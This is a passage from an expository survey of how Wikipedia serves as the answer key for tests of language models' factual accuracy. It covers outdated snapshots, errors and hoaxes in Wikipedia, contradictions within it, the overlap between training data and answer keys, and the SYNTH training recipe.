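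In *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, Martin and Van Durme (2026) tested a program that added facts from other language editions to English Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects, but held back any that contradicted the English article. They then had seven language models answer questions from the resulting articles.

| Text given to the model | Questions from the English article, % correct | Questions from other editions, % correct |
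|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| Original English article | 92.0 | 29.5 |
| English article with added facts | 87.7 | 69.2 |

On questions drawn from other editions, the models did worse with the English article than with no text. They presumably relied on the article even when it didn't contain the answer. A model that checks claims could likewise reject a true claim that it would have recognized without the article. Adding the missing facts more than doubled accuracy on those questions but lowered it by about four points on the English ones.

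Human fact-checkers could use a tool like *WikiGap* (2025), which displays facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions, in English translation, next to the English article that lacks them.

The best choice of edition depends on the comparison. To find out whether a model is more accurate in Spanish than in Korean, a tester should check both answers against the same reference, as Shafayat and colleagues did with English Wikipedia. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from the editions. To compare a French politician with an American one, it is fairer to use the English edition plus each person's local edition, and to report how often the editions conflict. Small editions need extra care because some of their articles are unreviewed machine translations.

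### When the facts change after the snapshot

A test can use the right language edition of Wikipedia but a snapshot from the wrong date. Suppose Griet Vanhoolde, an invented Flemish politician, was mayor of her town and married to an architect in April 2023. She became a regional minister in 2024, divorced the architect and married a judge in 2025, and died in May 2026. In late 2026, a tester asks two models about her and checks their answers against English Wikipedia as of April 2023.

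| Claim | Label from the 2023 snapshot | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mayor of her town | Supported | False |
| Is married to an architect | Supported | False |
| Is a living politician | Supported | False |
| Became a regional minister in 2024 | Not supported | True |
| Married a judge in 2025 | Not supported | True |
| Died in May 2026 | Not supported | True |

Suppose the older model makes the first three claims, the newer model makes the last three, and each also makes seven true claims about Vanhoolde's early life that the snapshot supports. Measured against the snapshot, the older model's precision is 100% and the newer model's is 70%, but their true precision is 70% and 100%, respectively.

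A typical biography will contain fewer changed facts, because people's birthplaces, degrees and past jobs stay the same. The size of the effect can be worked out. Let u be the share of a model's claims that concern something that has changed since the snapshot, and let r be the share of those claims in which the model gives the current version. In the rest, it gives the old version. If each snapshot supports the version that was current at the time in a share k of cases, then these claims contribute uk(1 − r) to the score with the old snapshot and ukr with a new one. Everything else being equal,

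$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = uk(1 - 2r)$$

Suppose that u is 5% and k is 80%. If the tester uses the old snapshot, a model that gives the current version 90% of the time loses 3.2 points, and a model that gives it only 20% of the time gains 2.4 points. Together, these shifts change the gap between the models by 5.6 points in favour of the outdated one, which could easily reverse a close ranking.

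The value of u is practically zero for a medieval bishop but could be well above 5% for a serving minister or a footballer in mid-career, so tests of living people in public life are the most sensitive to the date. Shafayat and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about the leaders of 2015, partly because very recent leaders might have too little written about them. That choice makes the test more stable, but the test can't show whether a model can name the leaders in office today.

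### How quickly answer keys go out of date

No study seems to have measured how fast the facts in Wikipedia biographies change, or scored the same biographies against Wikipedia snapshots from two dates. Amatya and colleagues came close by comparing Wikipedia text from 2023 with a current web search. But the web also contains older facts that Wikipedia never had, and they didn't separate the effect of this wider coverage from the effect of the Wikipedia text's age.

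The same problem would affect a comparison of two snapshots. Martin and Van Durme distinguish between revising a text to add information about an unchanged world and updating it because the world has changed. A 2026 article may support more claims than a 2023 one because the person has done new things, or because an editor added a degree from 1978. Only the new activities make claims in the old snapshot false. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) has collected the edits made since January 2020 in five language editions, including French and Bengali, which could help researchers tell these cases apart.

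The closest measurements concern general questions. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five popular question sets released between 2017 and 2023, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and used a search program to find the current answers. By 19 July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One set still gave China as the most populous country, though India had overtaken it. Depending on the model and the question set, 8% to 24% of the models' answers were up to date but marked wrong.

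These percentages cover only questions with changeable answers, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller. They are probably also too high, because human reviewers accepted only about 90% of the answers they checked from the search program. The 64% figure comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where a random answer key would be wrong about half the time, so some of those mismatches are likely to be errors in the comparison. A test's age alone is also a poor guide to how many of its answers are outdated, since the set with the fewest outdated answers dates from 2019 and is older than the sets from 2022 and 2023.

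BoolQ comes with a short passage for each question, and these old passages can also change a model's answers. Without the passages, the answers of the small model Qwen2.5-7B matched the current facts slightly more often than the outdated key. With the passages, they matched the key more often, by 12 percentage points. A model that looks people up in an old copy of Wikipedia could likewise replace a correct recent fact with an obsolete one, and a test based on the same copy would mark the obsolete fact correct.

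Dates make claims less vulnerable to this problem. "Was mayor in 2022" stays true after Vanhoolde leaves office, while "is the mayor" does not. But *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on current facts, using Wikipedia data, and found that their performance dropped by 21.7% on average when they also had to give the right dates.

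### A frozen copy or the live site

A frozen copy of Wikipedia makes a test repeatable. With the live site, if a model scores 70% in March and its successor scores 73% in September, the three extra points could come from facts that editors added in between. A copy from before ChatGPT's release also contains little AI-written text. But a frozen copy becomes a worse answer key every year, and it does so fastest for the newest models, whose training data covers the most recent events.

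The live Wikipedia site is current, but two test runs may check answers against different versions of a page. Testers can at least record which version they used. Shen and colleagues store the page and revision number of every passage in *FactNet*, and in a sample of a million they could find the exact passage again 99.63% of the time. This lets someone else repeat the check later, but it doesn't make runs that used different versions comparable.

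A tester can get most of both benefits by freezing a new copy for each round of tests and keeping the models' old answers. Rerunning the checker on those answers against the new copy shows how much of a change in score comes from changes in Wikipedia. This is much cheaper than hiring fact-checkers again, and it would provide the missing measurements of how much scores change between snapshots.

Individual claims may still need different dates. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) pairs dated questions with the snapshot from the nearest year, all snapshots up to that year, or the latest snapshot. The nearest snapshot is a sensible reference for "was mayor in 2022", while "is the mayor" needs the latest one. Checking claims against all the snapshots together would support more true claims about the past, but it would also mean accepting "is the mayor" years after Vanhoolde had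 left office.

The right date also depends on what the score is for. If a model finished training in early 2024, a snapshot from that time is a fair test of what it could have learned. But someone who asks the model about Vanhoolde in late 2026 needs to know whether its answer is true at that point. To test that, the tester needs a current article, even though the model could not have learned of her death.

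## Errors in Wikipedia and models that repeat them

Wikipedia articles also contain false statements. When an article is the answer key, a model that repeats one of its errors gains a point, and a model that gives the correct fact loses one.

### The four outcomes

Suppose Odile Brankaert was born in 1951, but an editor mistyped the year as 1957 in her Wikipedia article. One model gives 1957 and another gives 1951. The checker compares both answers with the article and labels 1957 "supported" and 1951 "refuted". Whenever an article covers a point, there are four possible outcomes, because the model's answer can be true or false and the checker can label it "supported" or "refuted" in either case.

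| | Article is right | Article is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the article | True claim, supported | False claim, supported |
| Model disagrees with the article | False claim, refuted | True claim, refuted (unless the model makes a different mistake) |

In the formula S = pc + (1 − p)e, a model that repeats a Wikipedia error raises the false-credit rate, e, and a model that corrects one lowers claim coverage, c.

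A third label helps with facts missing from Wikipedia, but not with errors in it. Brankaert's correct year of birth still counts as a mistake, and it gets the label "refuted", which testers have the most reason to trust.

The size of the effect depends on how the model behaves where the article is wrong. Let w be the share of a model's claims that concern such points. Among those claims, let m be the share that repeat the article's error and t the share that are true. (The rest are different mistakes, which the article refutes correctly.) These claims add wm to the support rate and wt to true precision, so the article's errors move the score away from the truth by

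$$w(m - t)$$

Suppose Wikipedia is wrong on 3% of a test's questions. A model that repeats 80% of those errors and corrects 10% scores 2.1 percentage points above its true accuracy, and a model that corrects 80% and repeats 10% scores 2.1 points below. If the two are equally accurate on the other questions, the second model is 2.1 points more accurate overall but scores 2.1 points lower on the test.

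Facts missing from Wikipedia usually distort an evaluation far more than errors in it do. But the errors matter more as models improve, especially to a tester who looks only at refuted claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which one is false, and the article is wrong about two of the others. The article could then refute three claims, two of them true. In the LLMpedia experiment, Wikipedia refuted only 1.2% of gpt-5-mini's claims, a rate so low that Wikipedia's own mistakes could account for a good part of it.

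### How errors get into articles and stay there

Many errors in Wikipedia are slips. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes how a Wikipedia editor with more than 50,000 edits asked ChatGPT 5 every day in October 2025 to find a mistake in that day's featured article, one of the 0.1% of articles that have passed Wikipedia's strictest review. The confirmed mistakes include several about people. The article on the historian Jozo Tomasevich listed Harvard as his alma mater, but he had only done research there and had earned his doctorate in Basel. The article on Angela Lansbury said that she had "assumed ownership" of the series *Murder, She Wrote*. An anonymous editor had added those words in 2008, probably meaning creative control, and they stayed for 17 years.

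Vandals insert false statements on purpose. Editors easily spot an insult, but a small, plausible change can last. In 2020, an apparent vandal changed the number of floors of a New York skyscraper to 70 in the article's fact box. The number was still there more than five years later, although the article's first paragraph gave 67.

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, distinguish hoax articles, whose subjects don't exist, from hoax facts, which are invented claims about real subjects. The best-known hoax fact about a person concerned the American journalist John Seigenthaler, whose Wikipedia article said he was once suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations.

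Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoax articles last, using 21,218 that editors of the English Wikipedia had discovered and deleted. Trusted volunteers check each new article, usually within an hour of its creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted longer than a year. Hoaxes that got through the first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

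These figures make Wikipedia look better protected than it is, because they leave out undiscovered hoaxes. They are also of little use for judging biography tests, which mostly concern real people and so are exposed to hoax facts, meaning single false statements in otherwise correct articles. Kumar and colleagues could not study hoax facts because Wikipedia has no tag for them. A false sentence added to an old article also doesn't go through the check that catches most hoax articles. Careful reading doesn't reliably catch hoaxes either. When people were shown a hoax article beside a genuine one and couldn't look anything up, they identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

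#### The man who did not invent the toaster

One Wikipedia hoax lasted ten years because newspapers and books copied it. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022) recounts that a university lecturer, warning his class in February 2012 not to rely on Wikipedia, mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex looked up the article and replaced the friend's name with that of Alan MacMasters, the classmate sitting next to him. According to the new version, MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

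The *Daily Mirror* soon included MacMasters's toaster in a list of British inventions. A year after the first edit, Alex wrote a whole article about MacMasters and illustrated it with a photograph of himself, edited to look Victorian. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* lists invented details such as MacMasters's dates (1865 to 1927) and his studies at the University of Edinburgh. More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. The Bank of England put him on a list of 989 scientists the public had nominated for the £50 note.

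Alex then cited some of this coverage in the article. This is circular sourcing, or "citogenesis". An editor adds a false claim without a good source, a journalist copies it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor cites the journalist's story as evidence for the claim. Later editors who check the footnote find a newspaper story that supports the claim. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing publications that rely on Wikipedia, but the rule is hard to apply when a newspaper doesn't reveal where it got a claim.

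The hoax ended in July 2022, after a 15-year-old boy noticed that the photograph looked edited and posted about it on Reddit, not knowing that the man was invented.

In 2021, a model asked about MacMasters could have scored 100% on FActScore by repeating his fictitious biography. If the model had replied that it knew of no such inventor, FActScore would have treated the reply as a refusal and left it out of the average. Searching more widely would not have exposed the hoax, since the books and newspapers gave the same account as Wikipedia.

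#### Philip Roth and the source of his novel

The novelist Philip Roth found a different kind of error, one that Wikipedia's rules made hard to remove. The article on *The Human Stain* described the novel as "allegedly inspired by" the life of the writer Anatole Broyard. In 2012, Roth asked Wikipedia through an intermediary to delete this. An administrator replied that Roth might be the greatest authority on his own work, "but we require secondary sources". Roth then explained in *An Open Letter to Wikipedia* (2012), published in the *New Yorker*, that he had barely known Broyard and that the book came from something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist at Princeton. In 1985, Tumin asked in class whether two absent students were "spooks", meaning ghosts, without knowing that they were Black and that the word was also a slur. The university investigated him for months before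 clearing him. The novel's hero loses his career over the same remark.

Wikipedia's editors had a reasonable defense. The Longest Now's *Open Letterer* (2012), a blog post about the dispute, quotes one of them from the article's discussion page. The passage reported the opinion of *New York Times* critic Michiko Kakutani and already mentioned that Roth disagreed. The editor argued that if Kakutani was wrong, Roth should complain to the newspaper. The post sides partly with Roth, arguing that people should not have to publish an essay elsewhere before Wikipedia can consider what they know about their own lives.

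The article could accurately report a critic's view even if the critic was wrong. An evaluation can easily miss this distinction because it checks such short claims. If a model states as fact that Broyard inspired the novel, a checker that overlooks the word "allegedly" may label the claim "supported". Before Roth's letter, the article would not have supported a model's correct claim that the inspiration was Tumin.

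Wikipedia's rules explain why such cases arise. Under the verifiability policy, as of April 2024, editors can't add something they are certain is true unless a reliable source has published it. People's published statements about themselves can count as sources, within limits, but a private message to an administrator can't, because readers can't check it. The policy used to put this as "verifiability, not truth". According to Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false*, this wording never meant that editors don't care about truth. Even so, an editor who follows the rules will reproduce a reliable newspaper's mistake if nobody has corrected it in print.

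Bayer found such a case in the article on the actor Chris Pratt, which said that *People* magazine had ranked him second among the sexiest men alive in 2014. ChatGPT flagged the claim on the grounds that *People* names a single winner and doesn't rank the others. After checking the magazine's coverage, Bayer thought ChatGPT was probably right. But the article cited a HuffPost story that clearly supported the ranking, so he recorded the case as inconclusive. If a tested model's answer had contradicted the ranking, the checker would have marked it wrong.

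### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one statement in Wikipedia conflicts with another. This is easier than measuring Wikipedia's error rate directly, which would require establishing the truth of a large random sample of its statements. The paper's program, CLAIRE, has a language model take a fact from one article, search the rest of Wikipedia for related passages, and use the results to choose further searches. The model can also look up technical terms and check whether two passages concern different people with the same name. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

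Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia as of 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed a contradiction for 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call this a lower bound because nobody searched by hand for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed.

One of their examples concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman born in 1492 who became duke of Châtellerault in 1515. One passage gives the correct year for the title, but a table in the article on the dukes of Châtellerault gives 1492. A checker that reads only one of these passages can label a claim about the title "supported" when the other would refute it.

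A contradiction proves that at least one of the two statements is wrong, but not which one, so the 3.3% is not an error rate. If exactly one statement in each pair were wrong, and the sampled statement were the wrong one half the time, about 1.6% of Wikipedia's facts would be false and contradicted elsewhere. The total error rate could be much higher, because this method can't detect an error that no other article contradicts, such as a wrong date in the only article that mentions a minor politician. The sample also covered all subjects, not just people.

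The effect of an error on a biography test depends on which article contains it. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, making him 34. FActScore's program would check Costa's age correctly because it reads only his own page, but a human fact-checker searching all of Wikipedia might find the wrong number. Searching more pages exposes the checker to more errors as well as more true facts.

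Semnani and colleagues also examined two test sets built from Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims with labels based on Wikipedia, they estimated that other passages in the encyclopedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported. For AmbigQA, a set of questions with short answers, the figure was 4.0%. These figures are more direct evidence about answer keys than the 3.3%, because researchers have used both sets to grade models. Neither set is limited to people.

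#### What kinds of errors they are

The same researchers compiled WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts from widely read or important articles. Of these facts, 331 conflict with another passage, but the researchers deliberately selected suspicious facts, so this share doesn't measure how common contradictions are. Numbers accounted for 54.7% of the conflicts. In 23.0% of all conflicts, the two numbers differed by just one unit, often a year. Logical contradictions, such as two different answers to a question that can have only one, made up 17.5%, and 6.0% concerned the identity of a person, organization or place.

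Biographies contain many dates, so tests of claims about people probably encounter numerical errors often. A model can also easily repeat a wrong year, because 1957 looks as plausible as 1951.

CLAIRE doesn't find these errors reliably enough to work alone. On the test half of WikiCollide, its verdicts were right 69.3% of the time, and like the other programs in the comparison, it often confused people who shared a name. One fact in the set gives 1859 as the birth year of a Jonathan Browning, half-brother of the gunmaker John Browning. Wikipedia also has an article about their father, Jonathan Browning, who was born in 1805. A hasty reader could mistake the two men for one and report a contradiction.

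But CLAIRE does help people find contradictions. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each searched for half an hour with the program and half an hour without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. A tester could also use it to find doubtful entries in an answer key before grading models.

### Statements without accessible evidence

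Another way to assess an article is to check whether its sources support it. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,485 articles about people. Its dataset, PeopleProfiles, includes everyone in the FActScore study, so it covers the articles that many biography tests use as the answer key.

A Wikipedia article opens with a short introduction, called the lead, which should summarize the body and often has no footnotes. Walden and colleagues split the lead and the body into small claims. They looked for evidence for each lead claim in the body, and for each footnoted body claim in the cited sources that were freely available online. GPT-4o-mini chose up to three sentences of evidence per claim and rated how strongly they supported or contradicted it.

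| Claims | Where the evidence should be | Unsupported, % |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Body of the same article | 19.3 |
| Body, with a footnote | Cited sources that are freely available | 26.5 |

Neither percentage is an error rate. Among the unsupported lead claims, Walden and colleagues found many dates and places of birth and death that appeared nowhere else in the article. This breaks Wikipedia's guidelines, but the details may well be correct. Many unsupported body claims were in articles that relied heavily on books or paywalled journalism, which the program couldn't read. Editors also sometimes put several footnotes at the end of a paragraph, so the source for one sentence may be attached to another.

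The labels are uncertain too. In a trial with 160 body claims, the human annotators agreed only moderately on how well the evidence supported a claim (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, so it may have misjudged the evidence for some of the claims it labeled unsupported.

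Under the two-label rule, Wikipedia would score about 73.5% if its footnoted claims were graded like a model's answer, with the accessible sources as the reference.

For 82% of the lead claims, the supporting sentences in the article's body had no footnote, so the claims couldn't be traced through the body to a source. If a model disagrees with the lead about someone's career, a tester often can't tell which is right from the article's references alone.

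### What ChatGPT found in featured articles

Bayer's experiment comes closer to measuring actual errors, because he checked each alleged error against sources himself. ChatGPT flagged 56 errors in 31 featured articles, and Bayer accepted 38 of them. He accepted at least one in 28 of the articles (90%).

The share of claims that are wrong is much lower than 90%. A featured article can easily contain several hundred claims, and he confirmed about 1.2 errors per article. If the average article had 300 claims, about one in 250 would be wrong. He considered most of the errors serious, but a few were nitpicky, and some were in captions or fact boxes that a biography test might never use. The true error rate may be higher, though, because the prompt asked for "at least one error" and ChatGPT may have stopped looking after finding one or two. Ordinary articles have had much less review than featured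 ones and probably contain more errors per claim.

The experiment shows that a model can be right where Wikipedia is wrong, but not that a model can replace Wikipedia as the answer key. About a third of ChatGPT's error reports did not hold up, sometimes because it had misread the page. For instance, it reported that a Terraria sales figure had the wrong citation, although the cited story contained the figure.

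In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied the corrections that newspapers print, wrote artificial errors of the same kinds, and asked models to mark the wrong words. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of only 52%. This doesn't conflict with Bayer's result, because marking every wrong word is harder than finding one mistake in a long article. But it suggests that a model asked to correct an answer key would miss many human errors.

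### Whether models repeat Wikipedia's errors

The error rate of the articles is roughly w. The effect of those errors on a model's score also depends on m, the share of them that the model repeats, and t, the share that it corrects. No study seems to have measured m or t by asking models about known Wikipedia errors about people.

Models probably repeat some of Wikipedia's errors, mainly because most were trained on it. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. It tested for these with questions about common misconceptions and argued that making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem. The results don't carry over directly to Wikipedia's errors about people, because a misconception appears on thousands of web pages, while a wrong birth year may appear on only one.

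More recent work shows that a small number of Wikipedia edits can affect a model. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. They further trained one copy of a small Llama model on text from these edits and another on unrelated Wikipedia text. The copy trained on the edits was 32% better at predicting animal welfare text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability.

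This is far from showing that a model would repeat a false date. The edits were accurate, and the researchers measured prediction rather than answers to questions. The extra training used only 118 passages, so each had far more weight than it would among the billions of pages in a full training run. Any other text about animal welfare might have had the same effect.

Chatbots that search the web can repeat a falsehood without having learned it in training. In 2026, the journalist Germain published a blog post ranking himself first among technology reporters who compete at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Futurism reports that Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. A false Wikipedia article would have a similar effect, though in this case hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the chatbots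 had little to compare the post with.

Correcting a source may not stop models from repeating its errors. Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate 217 retracted scientific papers. The model failed to recognize their serious mistakes and rated some of the papers as world-leading. A model could similarly go on naming Alan MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster long after Wikipedia had deleted its article about him.

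#### An experiment that would measure it

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so researchers could directly test whether models repeat its errors. They would first collect false statements about people that had stayed in Wikipedia for at least several months before editors corrected them using a good source. About 100 statements would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that a model repeats. The contradictions in WikiCollide and the corrections made by editors like Bayer would supply some of these statements. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 proven hoax articles and about 30,000 similar genuine ones, could supply invented people for a separate part of the test.

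For each error, the researchers would record when it appeared, when it disappeared and whether other websites had copied it. They would then ask each model a neutral question, such as "When was Odile Brankaert born?", several times with web search off. The question must not mention the wrong answer, since that could prompt the model to repeat it. They would classify each reply as Wikipedia's error, the truth, a different error or a refusal. Leaving out refusals, m is the share of replies that repeat Wikipedia's error and t is the share that give the truth.

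A model could still match Wikipedia's error by chance, especially when the error is a birth year that is off by one. The researchers would therefore pick a second wrong answer that Wikipedia never contained, such as a year off by one in the other direction. If models gave Wikipedia's wrong year much more often than this one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Errors that other websites had copied need separate results, because a model could have learned them from one of those sites, such as a newspaper's, rather than from Wikipedia.

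To establish that Wikipedia caused the repetition, researchers would have to control what a model is trained on. They could change randomly chosen facts in a private copy of Wikipedia, train a small model on it, and train a second model on the unchanged copy. The difference between the two models' answers would show the effect of the changes, though a small model might repeat errors more or less often than a large one. Researchers should not plant falsehoods in the live encyclopedia, where the falsehoods could harm real people and spread as the toaster story did.

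Finally, they would have the models in the main test write full biographies of the same people and score each biography twice, once against the article with the error and once against the same article with only that error corrected. A later version of the article would also contain new facts, which could also affect the score. The difference between the two scores would be the number of points each model had gained or lost because Wikipedia was wrong.

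## Wikipedia as both training text and answer key

Nearly all language models learn from Wikipedia, and testers then check the models' answers against it. This creates training overlap, meaning that the answer key is also part of the text the models learned from.

Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Wikipedia made up 3% of the training mix, and the model went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered web pages that supplied most of the mix. Meta reported in 2023 that Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the mix for its largest LLaMA model, which went through Wikipedia about two and a half times and the main set of web pages about once.

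Companies seldom publish such figures for their newest models, so testers usually have to assume overlap. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bases several tests on the assumption that most advanced models have learned from Wikipedia. This is very probably true, but the paper doesn't document it for the 13 models tested.

Using Wikipedia as both training text and answer key raises three separate questions: whether the test is unfair, whether the score carries over to people and facts outside Wikipedia, and whether the model and the answer key share the same errors.

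### Learning the material or learning the test

A model trained on Wikipedia is like a student who has read the textbook, not one who has seen the exam questions in advance. The question "When was Odile Brankaert born?" tests recall. A model that answers without a web search can recall the year only if it was in the training data, and the test is just as fair if the source was her Wikipedia article.

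Leaked questions and answers are a separate problem, because a model can memorize a published test. To prevent this, Bang and colleagues use a program to generate 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia articles for each evaluation. Over three rounds with different questions, the scores varied by only about one percentage point on average.

These questions were hard for the models despite the overlap. GPT-4o did best, with 52.6% correct, but 45% of the answers it attempted were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer 83% of the questions, although its training data presumably contained the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet also made more errors about articles on the fringes of Wikipedia's network of links, whose content probably appears less often in other training text. These models are old, but the results show that a model can be trained on an article without being able to reproduce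 much of it.

### Consistent with the training data, or true

Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factual error. In their terms, a model hallucinates if its answer is inconsistent with its training data or with the text the user supplied, and it makes a factual error if the answer is wrong about the world. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is a factual error, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches the training data.

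The two standards can disagree in both directions.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the training data | Brankaert was born in 1951, as her article states | Alan MacMasters invented the toaster |
| Not consistent with the training data | Brankaert has two daughters, if the model merely guessed it | Brankaert swam at the Olympics |

A test called LongWiki applies this distinction to longer answers. Its procedure is almost the same as FActScore's, but Bang and colleagues interpret the result as a measure of consistency with training data, not of truth. They left out web search because the web could confirm facts that were not in the training data.

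This is a sensible use of overlap, but Wikipedia is only one part of what a model learns from. If a model learned about Brankaert's daughters from a local newspaper and mentioned them, LongWiki would count that as a hallucination, even though it isn't one by LongWiki's definition. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 71%, but the share of its claims consistent with its training data was probably higher.

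### How overlap raises the score

In the formula S = pc + (1 − p)e, training on Wikipedia can raise p, c and e. The model may learn more facts, a real improvement that raises true precision, p. A model trained on Wikipedia several times will tend to mention what encyclopedias mention, so the article supports more of its true claims and c rises. The model may also learn Wikipedia's mistakes, which raises e.

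Suppose two models are equally truthful, but one had much more Wikipedia text in its training data.

| | Little Wikipedia | Much Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| True precision, p | 80% | 80% |
| Claim coverage, c | 60% | 85% |
| False-credit rate, e | 2% | 10% |
| Support rate, S | 48.4% | 70% |

The second model scores 21.6 points higher but is no more truthful. The rise in c accounts for 20 of those points and the rise in e for the other 1.6.

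Errors that a model shares with Wikipedia raise its score only slightly, but a tester can't find them by checking more carefully against the same article. Suppose Wikipedia is wrong on 2% of the details a model covers, and the model repeats 80% of these errors. Then 1.6% of the model's claims are copied errors that get marked correct. A source that was wrong equally often, but independently of Wikipedia, would also be wrong on only about one in 50 of those details, so fewer than one in 3,000 of the model's claims would be copied errors marked correct. Independent sources can be hard to find, though, since books and newspapers sometimes copy Wikipedia's errors, as they did with the toaster hoax.

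### A model built from the answer key

*It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a recipe in which Wikipedia supplies nearly everything a small model learns. SYNTH's developers started from about 58,700 articles. Of these, 50,000 came from a list of important subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and the rest covered law, medicine and chemistry. The developers used every section of the top 10,000 articles on the list, but only the introductions of the other 40,000.

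One program writes questions about each passage, going over it 100 times and varying the type of question, the difficulty and the language. Another program answers them, using the passage and a related one, and writes out its reasoning. For about a fifth of the questions, the right response is to decline, hedge or correct a false assumption. Together with some other exercises, such as arithmetic and editing, this turns about 80 million tokens of source text into nearly 80 billion tokens of training text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

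The developers then asked their models "What do you know about" each of 500 subjects from the same articles, about a quarter of them people. (They give the number of articles as 52,183 and don't explain why it differs from 58,700.) They scored the answers much as FActScore does, but with three labels. The table compares the largest SYNTH model, Baguettotron-MoE, with OLMoE, which was trained on web data and uses about as many parameters per token.

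| Share of claims, % | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | 46.0 | 10.3 | 43.6 |
| OLMoE | 33.1 | 7.0 | 59.9 |

Baguettotron-MoE's support rate is 13 points higher, although Wikipedia also contradicts more of its claims. Among only the claims that Wikipedia either supports or contradicts, the two models' support rates are nearly equal, at about 82% and 83%. Higher claim coverage would produce this pattern, since a model that learned only from encyclopedia passages makes more claims that an encyclopedia can confirm. But some of the remaining claims may be invented, so part of the 13-point gap could reflect a real difference in accuracy.

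The score shows that the recipe teaches facts efficiently, since Baguettotron-MoE learned from about 50 billion tokens and OLMoE from about 5 trillion. The test also checks more than memorized wording, because the training questions don't seem to have included this prompt. The developers didn't find it in a sample of 5,000.

#### Subjects outside the training articles

To find out whether the score carried over, the developers chose 600 other subjects that had good Wikipedia articles but were not among the training articles. They matched the new subjects to the original 500 by page views and subject type. They also searched the training text for the new subjects' titles and found that 302 never appeared.

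| | Baguettotron-MoE, declined, % | Baguettotron-MoE, precision, % | OLMoE, declined, % | OLMoE, precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training subjects | 19.8 | 81.8 | 0.8 | 82.7 |
| New subjects | 66.8 | 61.7 | 7.2 | 81.1 |
| New subjects, title never in training text | 74.2 | 55.2 | 11.9 | 77.5 |

Precision here is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, out of those it either supports or contradicts, counting only answers in which the model didn't decline. Baguettotron-MoE's precision fell by 20 points on the new subjects, so its original score was a poor guide to subjects it wasn't trained on. However, it declined to answer about two thirds of the time, which is much better than inventing an answer.

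The drop would have been easy to miss if the replies in which Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer had been counted. Those replies often contained claims, mostly about the model's own lack of knowledge, and the checker marked many of those claims as supported. Counting them would have put the model's precision on the new subjects at 77%, only five points below its result on the training subjects.

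OLMoE's precision hardly changed, but this doesn't show that it would be as precise about people without a Wikipedia article. All 600 new subjects have one, and OLMoE had probably learned from many of those articles or from web pages on the same subjects. When Zhao and colleagues compared subjects with and without a Wikipedia page, models did worse on those without.

The OLMoE results also show how much the choice of reference text matters. The share of all OLMoE's claims that were supported rose from 33% for the training subjects to 42% for the new ones. This is probably because the developers checked claims about the new subjects against whole articles, but checked claims about the training subjects against only the training passages.

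### Rewarding what Wikipedia supports

Some developers also use Wikipedia to decide which of a model's answers training should encourage. Tian and colleagues, for example, trained a model to produce biographies with a higher share of claims supported by Wikipedia. They used ten biographies of each of 296 people for training and tested the model on 59 other people. Everyone in both groups had a Wikipedia page, because the scoring program needs one.

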